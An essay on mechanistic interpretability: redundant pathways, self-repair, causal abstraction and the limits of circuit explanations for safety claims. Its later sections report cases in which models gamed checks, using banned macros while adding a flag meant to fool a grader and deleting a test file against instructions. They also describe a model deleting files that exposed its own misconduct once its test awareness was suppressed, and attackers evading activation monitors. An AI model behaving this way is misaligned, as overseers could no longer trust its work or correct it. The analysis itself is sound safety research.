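Critics think criteria of this kind pick out the wrong level. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that explanations chosen this way can be so abstract that they are almost vacuous. For example, "the target was of a kind that makes Sophie peck" covers every case but explains very little. Woodward reformulated proportionality in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) partly to answer such criticism.

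Franklin-Hall's worry is partly justified for Redundant. The same rule defines Z and produces y, so saying that y equals Z is close to saying that y equals y. The explanation is informative only because it also makes claims that could be wrong. It implies that the input affects the output only through these two components, and that nothing else in the network matters once their total is known. Those would be substantial claims about a large language model.

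### Gene knockouts with no visible effect

Biologists have decades of experience with parts whose removal seems to change nothing. In a knockout experiment, the counterpart of an ablation, they disable one gene in a mouse and look for differences. In *Robustness and Modularity*, Boone cites the philosopher Sandra Mitchell's estimate that about 30% of knockouts have little or no visible effect, along with other estimates of between 10% and 15%.

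Some of these genes have effects that nobody has looked for. The German Mouse Clinic used standardised tests to examine more than 80 knockout lines and found previously unknown effects in 95% of them. Mice without one receptor seemed normal until researchers made them swim during a stress test and noticed that they stayed wet longer. Their coats held nearly twice as much water as usual because a gland wasn't working properly. Similarly, a component that seems idle on IOI prompts could matter for text that nobody has tried.

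In other cases, the animal does compensate. Boone distinguishes redundancy, in which a similar part fills in for the missing one, from reorganisation, in which several different parts change what they do. An engine with a spare carburettor would have redundancy, while one that lost its spark plugs and switched to running as a diesel would have reorganised. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001) use *degeneracy* to mean that structurally different components perform the same function. Boone considers this closer to redundancy, although biologists often use the word for reorganisation as well.

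Some backup name movers in GPT-2 small fit Edelman and Gally's definition better than A1 and A2 do, because they can help restore the right answer even though they work slightly differently from the regular name movers.

### Does compensation break modularity?

Mitchell thinks reorganisation is a serious problem for the usual way of finding causes. Researchers who intervene on a system generally assume that it is modular. Woodward calls a set of equations modular if each holds under some range of changes to its inputs and an intervention can override any one of them while leaving the others intact. Mitchell argues that if a network of genes rewires itself after a knockout, the other equations don't stay intact, so researchers learn little from the experiment about how the genes worked before. She concludes that biology needs new methods and a new account of causation.

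Boone replies that apparent rewiring is often feedback. His best example is the Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum that fires in bursts. The bursts depend on a small net flow of charge into the cell, and sodium normally supplies most of it. In 2005, Andrew Swensen and Bruce Bean blocked part of the sodium current with a drug. This changed the shape of the cell's electrical pulse, which roughly halved the flow of potassium out of the cell. Less charge came in and less went out, so the bursts continued. The drug reduced the potassium flow through a chain of causes that the researchers could trace, but it didn't change the relation between that flow and the bursts.

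Self-repair in a neural network is an even clearer case. In Backup, ablating A1 overrides whatever normally sets A1 but leaves the equations A2 = x(1 − A1) and y = A1 + A2 unchanged. A2 becomes active only because its input has changed. The same holds for an ablated transformer, whose weights stay fixed throughout the experiment. There is also no feedback within a single pass, since later layers can't affect earlier ones, though feedback can arise when a model takes its own generated text as input. Compensation after an ablation therefore doesn't show that the network has violated the assumption behind the experiment.

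It can still hide a cause. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = A1 + x(1 − A1). When x is 1, y is 1 whatever the value of A1, because A1 raises the output directly and lowers it by the same amount through A2. Methods that infer causes from statistical data usually assume that such exact cancellation is extremely unlikely. Boone suggests that it may be common in robust systems, at least over part of a variable's range. The Purkinje cell's bursts, for example, survive the loss of up to about half of the sodium conductance, but not more.

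How long researchers wait after an intervention also matters. Swensen and Bean also studied mice bred without the gene for one type of sodium channel, and found that the animals' cells had compensated differently, mainly with a larger calcium current. Ablating a component in a frozen model is like giving the drug, while continuing to train the model after the ablation is more like deleting the gene, because the weights can change too. The results of one experiment may not predict those of the other.

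In *Functional Stability and Systems Level Causation*, Anders Strand and Gry Oftedal use the stability of biological functions to argue that causes exist at a higher level than single genes. They have also proposed changing the resolution of the causal model when a knockout has no visible effect. At a lower resolution, several genes become one variable, and the animal depends on that variable even if it doesn't depend on any one gene. At a higher resolution, the model includes intermediate steps, so researchers can trace a single gene's influence step by step.

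Both moves work for the tiny networks. Replacing A1 and A2 with Z lowers the resolution and restores the dependence, because y is 0 whenever Z is 0. This coarser model explains why the output survives the loss of a component. Adding a variable for the signal on each connection raises the resolution. This finer model explains how the output came about, because cutting the connection from A1 to the output shows that A1 produced the output in Backup.

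### Causal abstraction

To say exactly when a coarser model fits a network, interpretability researchers use causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start with a detailed model L, such as a network, and a simpler one H, such as an algorithm. They need two translations. One, τ, turns states of L into states of H, and the other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The models match if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

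τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left side, we run the network with the intervention and then translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. If the two results always agree, the algorithm predicts what the interventions do to the network.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone doesn't locate the algorithm's variables in the network. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own group of low-level parts and a rule for reading its value from them. The groups can't overlap, and some parts may not belong to any group. Even so, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that the same two models can have more than one alignment.

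Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that compares two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. For the first pair, with inputs x₁ and x₂, it has two units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If the inputs are both 0 or both 1, the units are (0, 0). If they differ, the units are (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which input is larger. An algorithm for the task needs only a variable B that is 1 if the units are equal and 0 otherwise. So (1, 0) and (0, 1) both realize "different" within one network, and the algorithm treats them alike.

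Researchers can't try every intervention on a large model, so they usually test a sample by swapping values between runs. They choose a base input and a source input, then run the algorithm on the base input but give one variable the value it has on the source input. They do the same in the network with the parts assigned to that variable. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of examples on which the algorithm's and the network's outputs agree.

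*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls the algorithm a faithful interpretation of the network when the match is perfect. In the terms used earlier, this is interventional faithfulness.

### One variable for three networks

The algorithm to test on the tiny networks has one intermediate variable, Z, with Z = x and y = Z. The base and source inputs can each be 0 or 1, which gives four combinations. The table compares two ways of locating Z in the networks. Matching Z to A1 alone means copying only A1 from the source run. In Shared, A1 is at most ½, so Z is read as 2 × A1.

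| Network | Accuracy with Z matched to A1 alone | Accuracy with Z matched to both, using Z = min(1, A1 + A2) |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Backup | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Shared | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

When the base input is 1 and the source input is 0, the algorithm outputs 0. Copying only A1 = 0 into Redundant leaves A2 at 1, so the network still outputs 1. In Backup, A2 switches on and the output is also 1. Shared outputs ½ whenever the two inputs differ, which is wrong in both cases. The score therefore shows that A1 isn't the whole variable in any of the three networks. Copying both components gives the right answer every time, because their source values when x is 1 are (1, 1) in Redundant, (1, 0) in Backup and (½, ½) in Shared, and Z is 1 for each pair.

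The equation y = Z also holds under the ablations described earlier. Without A1, for example, Z and the output are both 1 in Redundant and Backup, and both ½ in Shared. The equation fails in Backup and Shared if someone forces both components to 1, because these networks then output 2 while Z is 1 by definition. It holds for all three networks only if A1 + A2 is at most 1 or the interventions copy values from normal runs.

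A perfect score for all three networks means that the algorithm can't distinguish them. The algorithm leaves out whether A2 is active, whether one component is enough, and whether A2 would replace A1. To predict what will happen to y if A1 fails, we need to know what would happen to Z, which depends on the equations for A1 and A2. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's work, allows for this by treating the independence of a higher level as partial, so that only some lower-level details stop mattering once the higher-level facts are fixed.

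So "the two components together carry x to y" is a faithful explanation of each network, in the interventional sense and within the stated range, but not a full account of any of them. It is enough to explain what the pair computes, but not how well the network would withstand damage.

### Can any network fit any algorithm?

In the tiny networks, the rule for Z was fixed in advance. Real networks seldom store a variable in a separate group of neurons, so researchers usually translate the activations into new coordinates first. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes how they apply a reversible map, swap values in the new coordinates, and map the result back. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers found no group of neurons that directly matched the algorithm in a network trained on the pairs task, but did find a match after rotating the activation space. Methods such as distributed alignment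 search learn the map from examples.

The more freedom we have in choosing how to map an explanation onto a system, the less a match between them shows. Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem about physical systems long before anyone applied it to language models. If any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, almost anything, including a rock, can count as running a program.

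Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for neural networks in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. One assumption is that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so the map can recover the whole input from the activations. Another is that every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output, so the map can use ones that produce the answer the algorithm requires. Together, these assumptions allow the algorithm's computation to take place in the map. The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed one by one and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

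Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. On IOI, the algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers looked for it in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible enough map, accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training.

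A random network has no mechanism for identifying indirect objects, so the match must come from what the map learned. High interchange intervention accuracy can be as misleading as a circuit that scores well when run alone, because both tests let experimenters build a solution that the network doesn't use.

### Restricting the map

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, on the assumption that networks encode features as directions. The IOI results give this some support, since linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify the restriction formally. Linear maps would also miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, and researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks trained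 to repeat sequences.

Linear maps can produce false matches too. The basic example in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, with an added neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so it never affects the model in normal use. But a direction halfway between it and the neuron that controls the verb links the two. Patching along this direction from a sentence about a woman can change "the man … is" to "the man … are", as if the model used gender to choose between singular and plural.

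Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathway is a special case of this, but here the direction that changes the output can be one the model ordinarily uses. The researchers proved that false matches exist for linear maps whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found the gender-to-number match in Pythia-1B without adding a neuron to the model.

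The claim that a model makes verbs plural because the subject is a woman is implausible. The "carry the one" step in two-digit addition is a more worrying example, because MIB had listed it as a plausible variable. Rotations hadn't found it in Llama 3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible linear map did. The map had joined one direction, which separates problems with a carry from those without, to another, which shifts the answer by ten. When the researchers removed both directions, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random directions left it at 99.1%.

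This is good evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on that pair of directions. The paper notes that other components could have compensated. The small drop is also larger than the variation between random removals, so the directions may contribute slightly. The result doesn't rule out that the model represents the carry somewhere else.

Geiger and colleagues respond to the triviality problem by separating implementation from explanation. They are willing to accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the map is complicated, because the match still lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. People usually want an explanation to help them predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that.

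This reply makes the dispute partly testable. The flexible map had low accuracy when the IOI test prompts used different names from the training prompts. It had learned something about the names it had seen rather than a general way to read the order of names from the model. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task.

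New inputs aren't a complete safeguard, because the random models had scored 100% on test prompts that reused familiar names. Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If that works equally well, the match isn't evidence that the model learned anything. They can then check whether removing the proposed variable harms the behaviour, as the carry experiment did, although self-repair may hide the damage. These checks test whether the network, rather than the map, performs the computation, and an explanation doesn't have to be unique to pass them.

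### Is this a limit on causal explanation itself?

Multiple realizability is a problem for any attempt to explain AI systems by breaking them into causal parts, according to an argument published on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. One piece of evidence is that attackers have preserved a model's harmful behaviour while changing its activations enough to evade activation monitors. Another is the Hydra effect, in which later layers partly made up for an ablated one. The argument's proponents conclude that networks can produce the same behaviour in so many ways that causal analysis of their parts may be of limited use for safety.

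The Hydra effect is weak support for such a broad claim. Much of the recovery came from late MLP layers that subtracted less than usual, which isn't a second way of producing the answer. Researchers also discovered and measured the effect by intervening on the network's parts. The effect shows that ablating one layer can be misleading, but researchers can address this with the same kind of analysis, for example by ablating several parts or measuring what each does in the intact model.

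Multiple realizability also does not by itself show that causal analysis is limited. McGrath and Russin reject a similar inference, that because different structures can do the same job, studying the structures won't help. If a network has three pathways to one output, that is itself a causal fact, which researchers can describe by listing the pathways or by grouping them under a variable like Z.

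The evidence about monitors raises a harder problem, because researchers can't group realizers without knowing what belongs in the group. Z covers both pathways in Redundant because there are only two. If an attacker can keep finding new activations that lead to the same behaviour, a variable defined from the known ones may not include the next. Researchers could define the variable as "any activations that lead to harmful output", but that definition would be vacuous in the way Franklin-Hall describes, and a monitor couldn't use it without already having the output.

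Multiple realizability therefore limits what researchers can infer from a set of known realizers, especially about the absence of a behaviour. The map that failed on unfamiliar names has the same weakness. A test that looks only at a model's answers also covers a limited set of cases, and it provides less information than causal analysis about which untested cases are likely to be different.

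## What different safety questions require of an explanation

An explanation that leaves out a pathway can be good enough for one safety claim and nearly useless for another. Researchers need to find only one way a model detects that it is being tested to show that it can, but they need to rule out every possible way to show that it can't.

| Safety claim | What the explanation has to establish | What a second pathway can do |
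|---|---|---|
| The model has a mechanism for X. | One pathway really produces X. | Hide the first from an ablation, but not make the claim false |
| The model doesn't do X, or training has removed X. | No pathway produces X. | Produce X anyway |
| The model will behave this way on new inputs. | Which pathway controls the output on those inputs | Take control there |
| The model gave this answer for an acceptable reason. | Whether an unacceptable reason would also have been enough | Decide the next case |

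### Showing that a mechanism exists

In the Redundant network, it is true that A1 can carry the input to the output, even though A2 can too.

Claims like this are common in system cards, the reports AI companies publish about how they tested a model. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a training task that prohibited macros. The model used macros anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", apparently to fool an automated check. The model's written output never mentioned a grader, but an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in words, gave the variable's purpose as "to signal to potential checkers".

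This is evidence that the model represented a grader, but not yet evidence of a mechanism, because Anthropic did not test whether the representation affected what the model did. The tool may also be wrong. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) points out that a verbalizer can hallucinate the reasoning it is supposed to reveal.

In a second case, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify any. The verbalizer's output again mentioned grading, but a sparse autoencoder showed no feature for it. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. If that is right, the model represented a grader, and an audit that used only the autoencoder would have missed it.

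### Deciding where to edit a model

A correct account of where a model carries a fact may not show where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts it could recall.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a kind of denoising. It adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right city. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how far the right answer's probability recovers. They changed the fact with ROME, which alters one weight matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer.

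Tracing results were little help in choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded almost everywhere, which left little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in any of these tests.

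They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do, and that an edit in one layer can override what others supply. In the Backup network, for example, when x is 1, A1 supplies the whole output and A2 is 0. Forcing A2 to −1 changes the output to 1 − 1 = 0 without changing A1, and undoing the change to A2 restores the original output. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited component normally held the fact, or that the old fact is gone.

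Choosing an effective intervention also doesn't require a detailed account of the mechanism. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) cites an experiment, described below, that suppressed a model's awareness of being tested. The most effective steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. It outperformed features from sparse autoencoders, a method researchers had spent years developing.

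### Showing that something is absent or gone

Suppose the output y stands for a dangerous capability, and developers delete A1 to remove it. In Redundant and Backup, A2 keeps the capability intact. In Shared, y falls to ½ when x is 1, which might look like partial success. But later training could easily restore the capability by doubling the weight on A2's signal, which would make the output 2 × ½ = 1.

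A model can also keep a capability it normally refuses to use. Google DeepMind researchers point out that if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, ablating that direction should make the model answer harmful requests. Any knowledge that reappears this way was already in the model, though a list of the prompts it refused wouldn't have revealed it.

Searching a model's features for the capability can also miss it. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment by Patrick Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features from a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Failing to find a deception feature in the smaller autoencoder would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks one, and the larger autoencoder may miss features too.

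Behavioural tests don't avoid the problem. If a model misbehaves 3% of the time, it will pass 100 independent tests in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. That calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Without a proof that covers the whole network, researchers can usually report only which pathways they looked for, how they looked, and that they didn't find any.

### Predicting what happens outside the test

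A model may pass a test because of a pathway that isn't active anywhere else. Let H be 1 if a request is harmful and T be 1 if the model recognises a test. Suppose two models each refuse a request when their score is at least 0.5:

Model P: score = 0.7H + 0.3T

Model Q: score = 0.3H + 0.7T

For a harmful request in a test, both models score 1 and refuse. For the same request in ordinary use, T is 0. P scores 0.7, so it still refuses, but Q scores 0.3, so it complies. Researchers can tell the models apart during testing by suppressing T.

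Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and that it behaved well when it did. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

Researchers at Anthropic chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent the concept of being tested. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as a description of a test and a description of an ordinary conversation. The researchers pushed the activations away from these directions while the model responded to scenarios meant to elicit misbehavior.

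| Evaluation | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with a direction suppressed | Misaligned actions by the older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | More than 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | More than 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

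Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. But the model also seems to have improved in other ways, since it still misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 on the first two evaluations. Google DeepMind's researchers make a stronger claim, that the original tests measured evaluation awareness instead of alignment and that suppressing this awareness revealed a misalignment rate of roughly 8%.

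That rate is hard to interpret because it comes from the most effective directions, at strengths Anthropic had tuned to produce large effects without garbling the output. Suppression may itself have caused some of the misbehaviour by impairing the model's reasoning. As a control, the researchers pushed along ten random autoencoder features, which produced no misaligned actions. But they matched the strength of these pushes to that used for the other autoencoder features, not for the directions from prompt pairs, so the control is weaker for those directions.

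The rate could also be too low. Suppose Model Q recognises tests through two representations, T₁ and T₂, each weighted 0.35. In a test, suppressing T₁ leaves a score of 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, and the model still refuses. Only suppressing both lowers the score to 0.3, its value in ordinary use. Anthropic suspects that evaluation awareness has many dimensions, some affecting what the model says about tests and others affecting its behaviour. If other representations remained active, even a rate of 0% under suppression wouldn't show that the model behaves well when it doesn't recognise a test. The measured rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on misbehaviour in ordinary use.

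Anthropic's later experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a better-matched control, which used random directions made from pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Suppressing the model's awareness of tests moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with users' misuse. It had little effect on deception, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with suppression, this version misbehaved less than two earlier models did without it.

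Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness, which was not always stated in its output. Reading a model's output is therefore not enough to check for evaluation awareness.

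### Checking the reason for an answer

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income or lives in a favoured postcode. For an applicant with both, "the income was high enough" is a true explanation of the approval, and changing only the postcode wouldn't affect the decision. An auditor who looked at this case might therefore conclude that the postcode plays no part.

Comparing two applicants with low incomes would show that postcode matters, because the one in the favoured postcode gets a loan and the other doesn't. The bank could truthfully tell the second applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision, but living in the favoured postcode would have changed it too. An auditor looking for an unacceptable reason, such as postcode, has to test cases where the acceptable reason, high income, is absent.

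The same question arises about a model's ethics in one of the Sonnet 4.5 transcripts, where the model could delete files that showed its own misconduct. It normally refused, citing transparency and honesty, and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed the direction that separates tests from conversations, the model deleted the files. The ethical reasons it had given may not have been enough to make it refuse without some recognition that it was being tested.

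This is one transcript, and Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may have degraded the model's reasoning. The test's influence may also have been benign, because recognising a test might make the model more likely to act on its ethical principles. But a user would still want to know whether the model would act on those principles when it doesn't recognise a test.

### How much can safety depend on interpretability?

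In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, hoped that looking inside models might make it possible to "systematically block all jailbreaks", the prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Meeting that goal would require that no working jailbreak remain, so a single one through an unknown pathway would defeat it.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. He used to think interpretability could, because it should be much harder for an AI system to fake its internal workings than its behaviour. He now thinks this argument rejects behavioural tests for missing a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. He asks how anyone could prove that a model contains no deception circuit, and whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99%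 of the model would be enough.

One reader of Nanda's post suggested a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. They would then have to check whether the understood part works well enough alone, which is easier than checking that something is absent from the whole model. But developers would have to deploy that part in place of the original model. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address.

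Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Nanda still thinks the field is worth pursuing as one safeguard among several, since it may catch problems that other methods miss.

Nanda's colleagues at Google DeepMind have changed their research accordingly. They list self-repair among the reasons that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far off, because it keeps causal interventions from giving clean information. They now measure progress by "proxy tasks", such as discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. They spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on technical measures, and say they learned far more from trying to use them. For instance, they had expected that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar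 data, but this mostly turned out to be false.

A proxy task can also miss a second pathway. Google DeepMind researchers give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging every method by such scores favours whatever beats a simpler baseline, even if it adds little understanding.

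In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of understanding networks completely. He compares such understanding to using a debugger instead of guessing at a program's faults from its printed output. He argues that understanding matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming. He also expects it to remain useful for future models that differ from today's.

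Gao's evidence is that his team can now explain behaviours about as complex as IOI with around half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the IOI circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each. Their circuits also pass a stricter test, in which everything outside the circuit is set to its average value over all the training data instead of over the task's prompts. But the team trained the models these circuits come from to be sparse, so the circuits don't show that ordinary models contain anything as simple. Gao also admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised.

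One commenter on Gao's post replied that a complete answer to any question about a model would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it. The commenter once hoped approximate arguments would be enough, but now thinks self-repair and heads that work against the right answer make even those hard in practice. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford, defends the field by its practical results, pointing out that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. That is a good reason to fund the research, but a discovery can be useful without covering every pathway.

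These positions are easier to reconcile if we separate the safety claims. The pragmatic approach can show that a model represents something dangerous, and it can sometimes predict how an intervention will change behaviour. Showing from a model's internals that it contains nothing dangerous would require something much closer to what Gao wants, which nobody has for a large model. Anthropic's 2026 system cards fit this division, since their interpretability findings are mostly about what a model does represent, such as evidence that Mythos 5 recognises some of its reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

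### What an auditor could accept

Lin and Liu want researchers to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment supports a causal claim. For activation patching, these include completeness (the circuit contains every causal pathway) and "pathway exclusivity" (the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway). Observing a large effect on the output doesn't test either assumption.

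Under this proposal, researchers would state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list their assumptions, offer a test or possible counterevidence for each, and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. The practice comes from economics, where researchers still disagree about causes but are expected to say what their estimates depend on.

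To show the need for this, Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. They report the same result for 30 more papers, but the coders read only the abstracts and basic details of those, so they couldn't have known whether the main texts had such a section. Lin and Liu may also give earlier work too little credit. Wang and colleagues didn't list their assumptions, but they did define a completeness test and report how badly their circuit could fail it.

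Lin and Liu accept that such sections could turn into boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to check for real tests. Even so, an auditor would learn something from a sentence such as "we did not check for dormant pathways" that they can't learn from a faithfulness score.

Regulators will need some such standard. Mahale quotes the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". People affected by certain decisions also have a right to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken". Neither provision requires an explanation to identify a unique circuit. But a description of the general logic of the bank's model would be misleading if it left out the postcode.

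Mahale proposes that a regulator accept a statement about a model's mechanism only if enough defensible analyses agree on it. The rule is

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of analyses that produce the most common statement and α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. With α = 0.2, at least 80% have to agree, and the most common statement about GPT-2 small reached only 41%. A regulator could apply the rule without deciding which analysis is best.

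The rule measures agreement, however, and agreement can be a poor guide to truth when pathways are redundant. Suppose half the analyses of Redundant name A1 as a sufficient pathway and half name A2. Then π* is 0.5 for each statement, and both fail although both are true. The statement that either component is sufficient could pass if the analysts tested for it. In Backup, every analyst who ablates one component at a time would agree that the output doesn't depend on A1, so π* would be 1 even though A1 produces the output on every normal run. Agreement is useful evidence only if the analyses could have detected the pathways that matter.

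A regulator could therefore reasonably accept one well-tested pathway as evidence that a mechanism exists, provided the company states the prompts and interventions it used. If the company claims that a capability is gone, the regulator should also ask for attempts to restore it, including by further training, preferably by people outside the company. A company that predicts how a model will behave on new inputs should state the range of inputs the prediction covers and monitor the model once it is in use. If the company claims that a decision had an acceptable reason, it should have to show what the model does when that reason is missing.

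## Explanations that cover every pathway without singling one out

A company that claims a capability is gone, or that a decision had an acceptable reason, is making a claim about all of a model's pathways, but a circuit usually describes only one. Researchers have responded by looking for kinds of explanation that cover the pathways together. Some also train networks differently, hoping to have fewer pathways to cover.

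### Listing every set that is enough

The simplest option is to report all the sets of components that can produce the behaviour. Suppose a network has three components that each copy the input x, and the output is 1 if at least two of them are active:

y = 1 if A1 + A2 + A3 ≥ 2, and y = 0 otherwise

Ablating any one component when x is 1 leaves two active, so the output doesn't change. Any two components produce the right output by themselves, and removing any two stops the behaviour, because the third isn't enough alone. If a researcher tested only A1 and A2, that pair could therefore look both sufficient and necessary, even though the other two pairs would give the same results.

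The table lists the minimal sets, meaning those that stop working if they lose any member. "Removing" a component means setting it to 0.

| The output is 1 if | Minimal sets that are enough | Minimal sets whose removal stops the behaviour | Shared core | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two is active (Redundant) | {A1}, {A2} | {A1, A2} | None | A1, A2 |
| Both of two are active | {A1, A2} | {A1}, {A2} | A1, A2 | A1, A2 |
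| Any two of three are active | {A1, A2}, {A1, A3}, {A2, A3} | {A1, A2}, {A1, A3}, {A2, A3} | None | A1, A2, A3 |

The shared core contains the components that appear in every sufficient set, and the union contains those that appear in at least one. Neither is a good summary by itself. In the two-out-of-three network, the core is empty, which could suggest that no component matters, while the union could suggest that all three are needed. Similarly, the 20 IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small have very few connections in common but together probably include most of the model.

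A blocking set is a set of components whose removal stops the behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved that the smallest sufficient circuit is the smallest set that shares at least one component with every blocking set. If a circuit shared no component with some blocking set, removing that set would leave the circuit intact, so the behaviour would have to both stop and continue. In the two-out-of-three network, any single component misses the blocking set formed by the other two, as A1 misses {A2, A3}, so the smallest circuit needs two components.

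Small blocking sets can be easier to find than the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components in image classifiers and used them to calculate a lower bound on circuit size. Some of the circuits they found matched this bound, so those circuits couldn't have been any smaller.

The proof assumes that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. That isn't true of most circuit tests. For example, adding a negative name mover to an IOI circuit lowers the right name's score. The assumption also fails in a toy network from the same paper, which combines six parts by XOR. The first part alone gives the right output. Adding the second makes the output wrong, and adding the third, which duplicates the second, corrects it. These three parts look like a minimal circuit because removing any one of them makes the output wrong, but removing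 the second and third together leaves a circuit that works.

Hadad and colleagues avoid this problem with a stricter test, which requires a circuit to match the network whatever values the left-out components take, including mixtures of values from different inputs. In Redundant, if x is 0 and A2 takes the value it has when x is 1, the output is wrongly 1, so A1 alone no longer passes. The only minimal circuit left is {A1, A2}. In the two-out-of-three network, however, all three pairs still pass, because the third component can't change the output on its own. Stricter tests can reduce the number of rival circuits, but sometimes several remain because the network really has several.

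To apply such tests to four small image classifiers, the researchers used verifiers, programs that prove a statement about every input in a continuous range instead of trying examples. Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by an ordinary search, which checks only sampled inputs, stayed close to the full network across the whole range, depending on the dataset. All the circuits found with the verifier did, and they were only slightly larger (about 16 neurons instead of 13 for the network that reads handwritten digits). But the verified search took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit, while the ordinary one took less than a second, and current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

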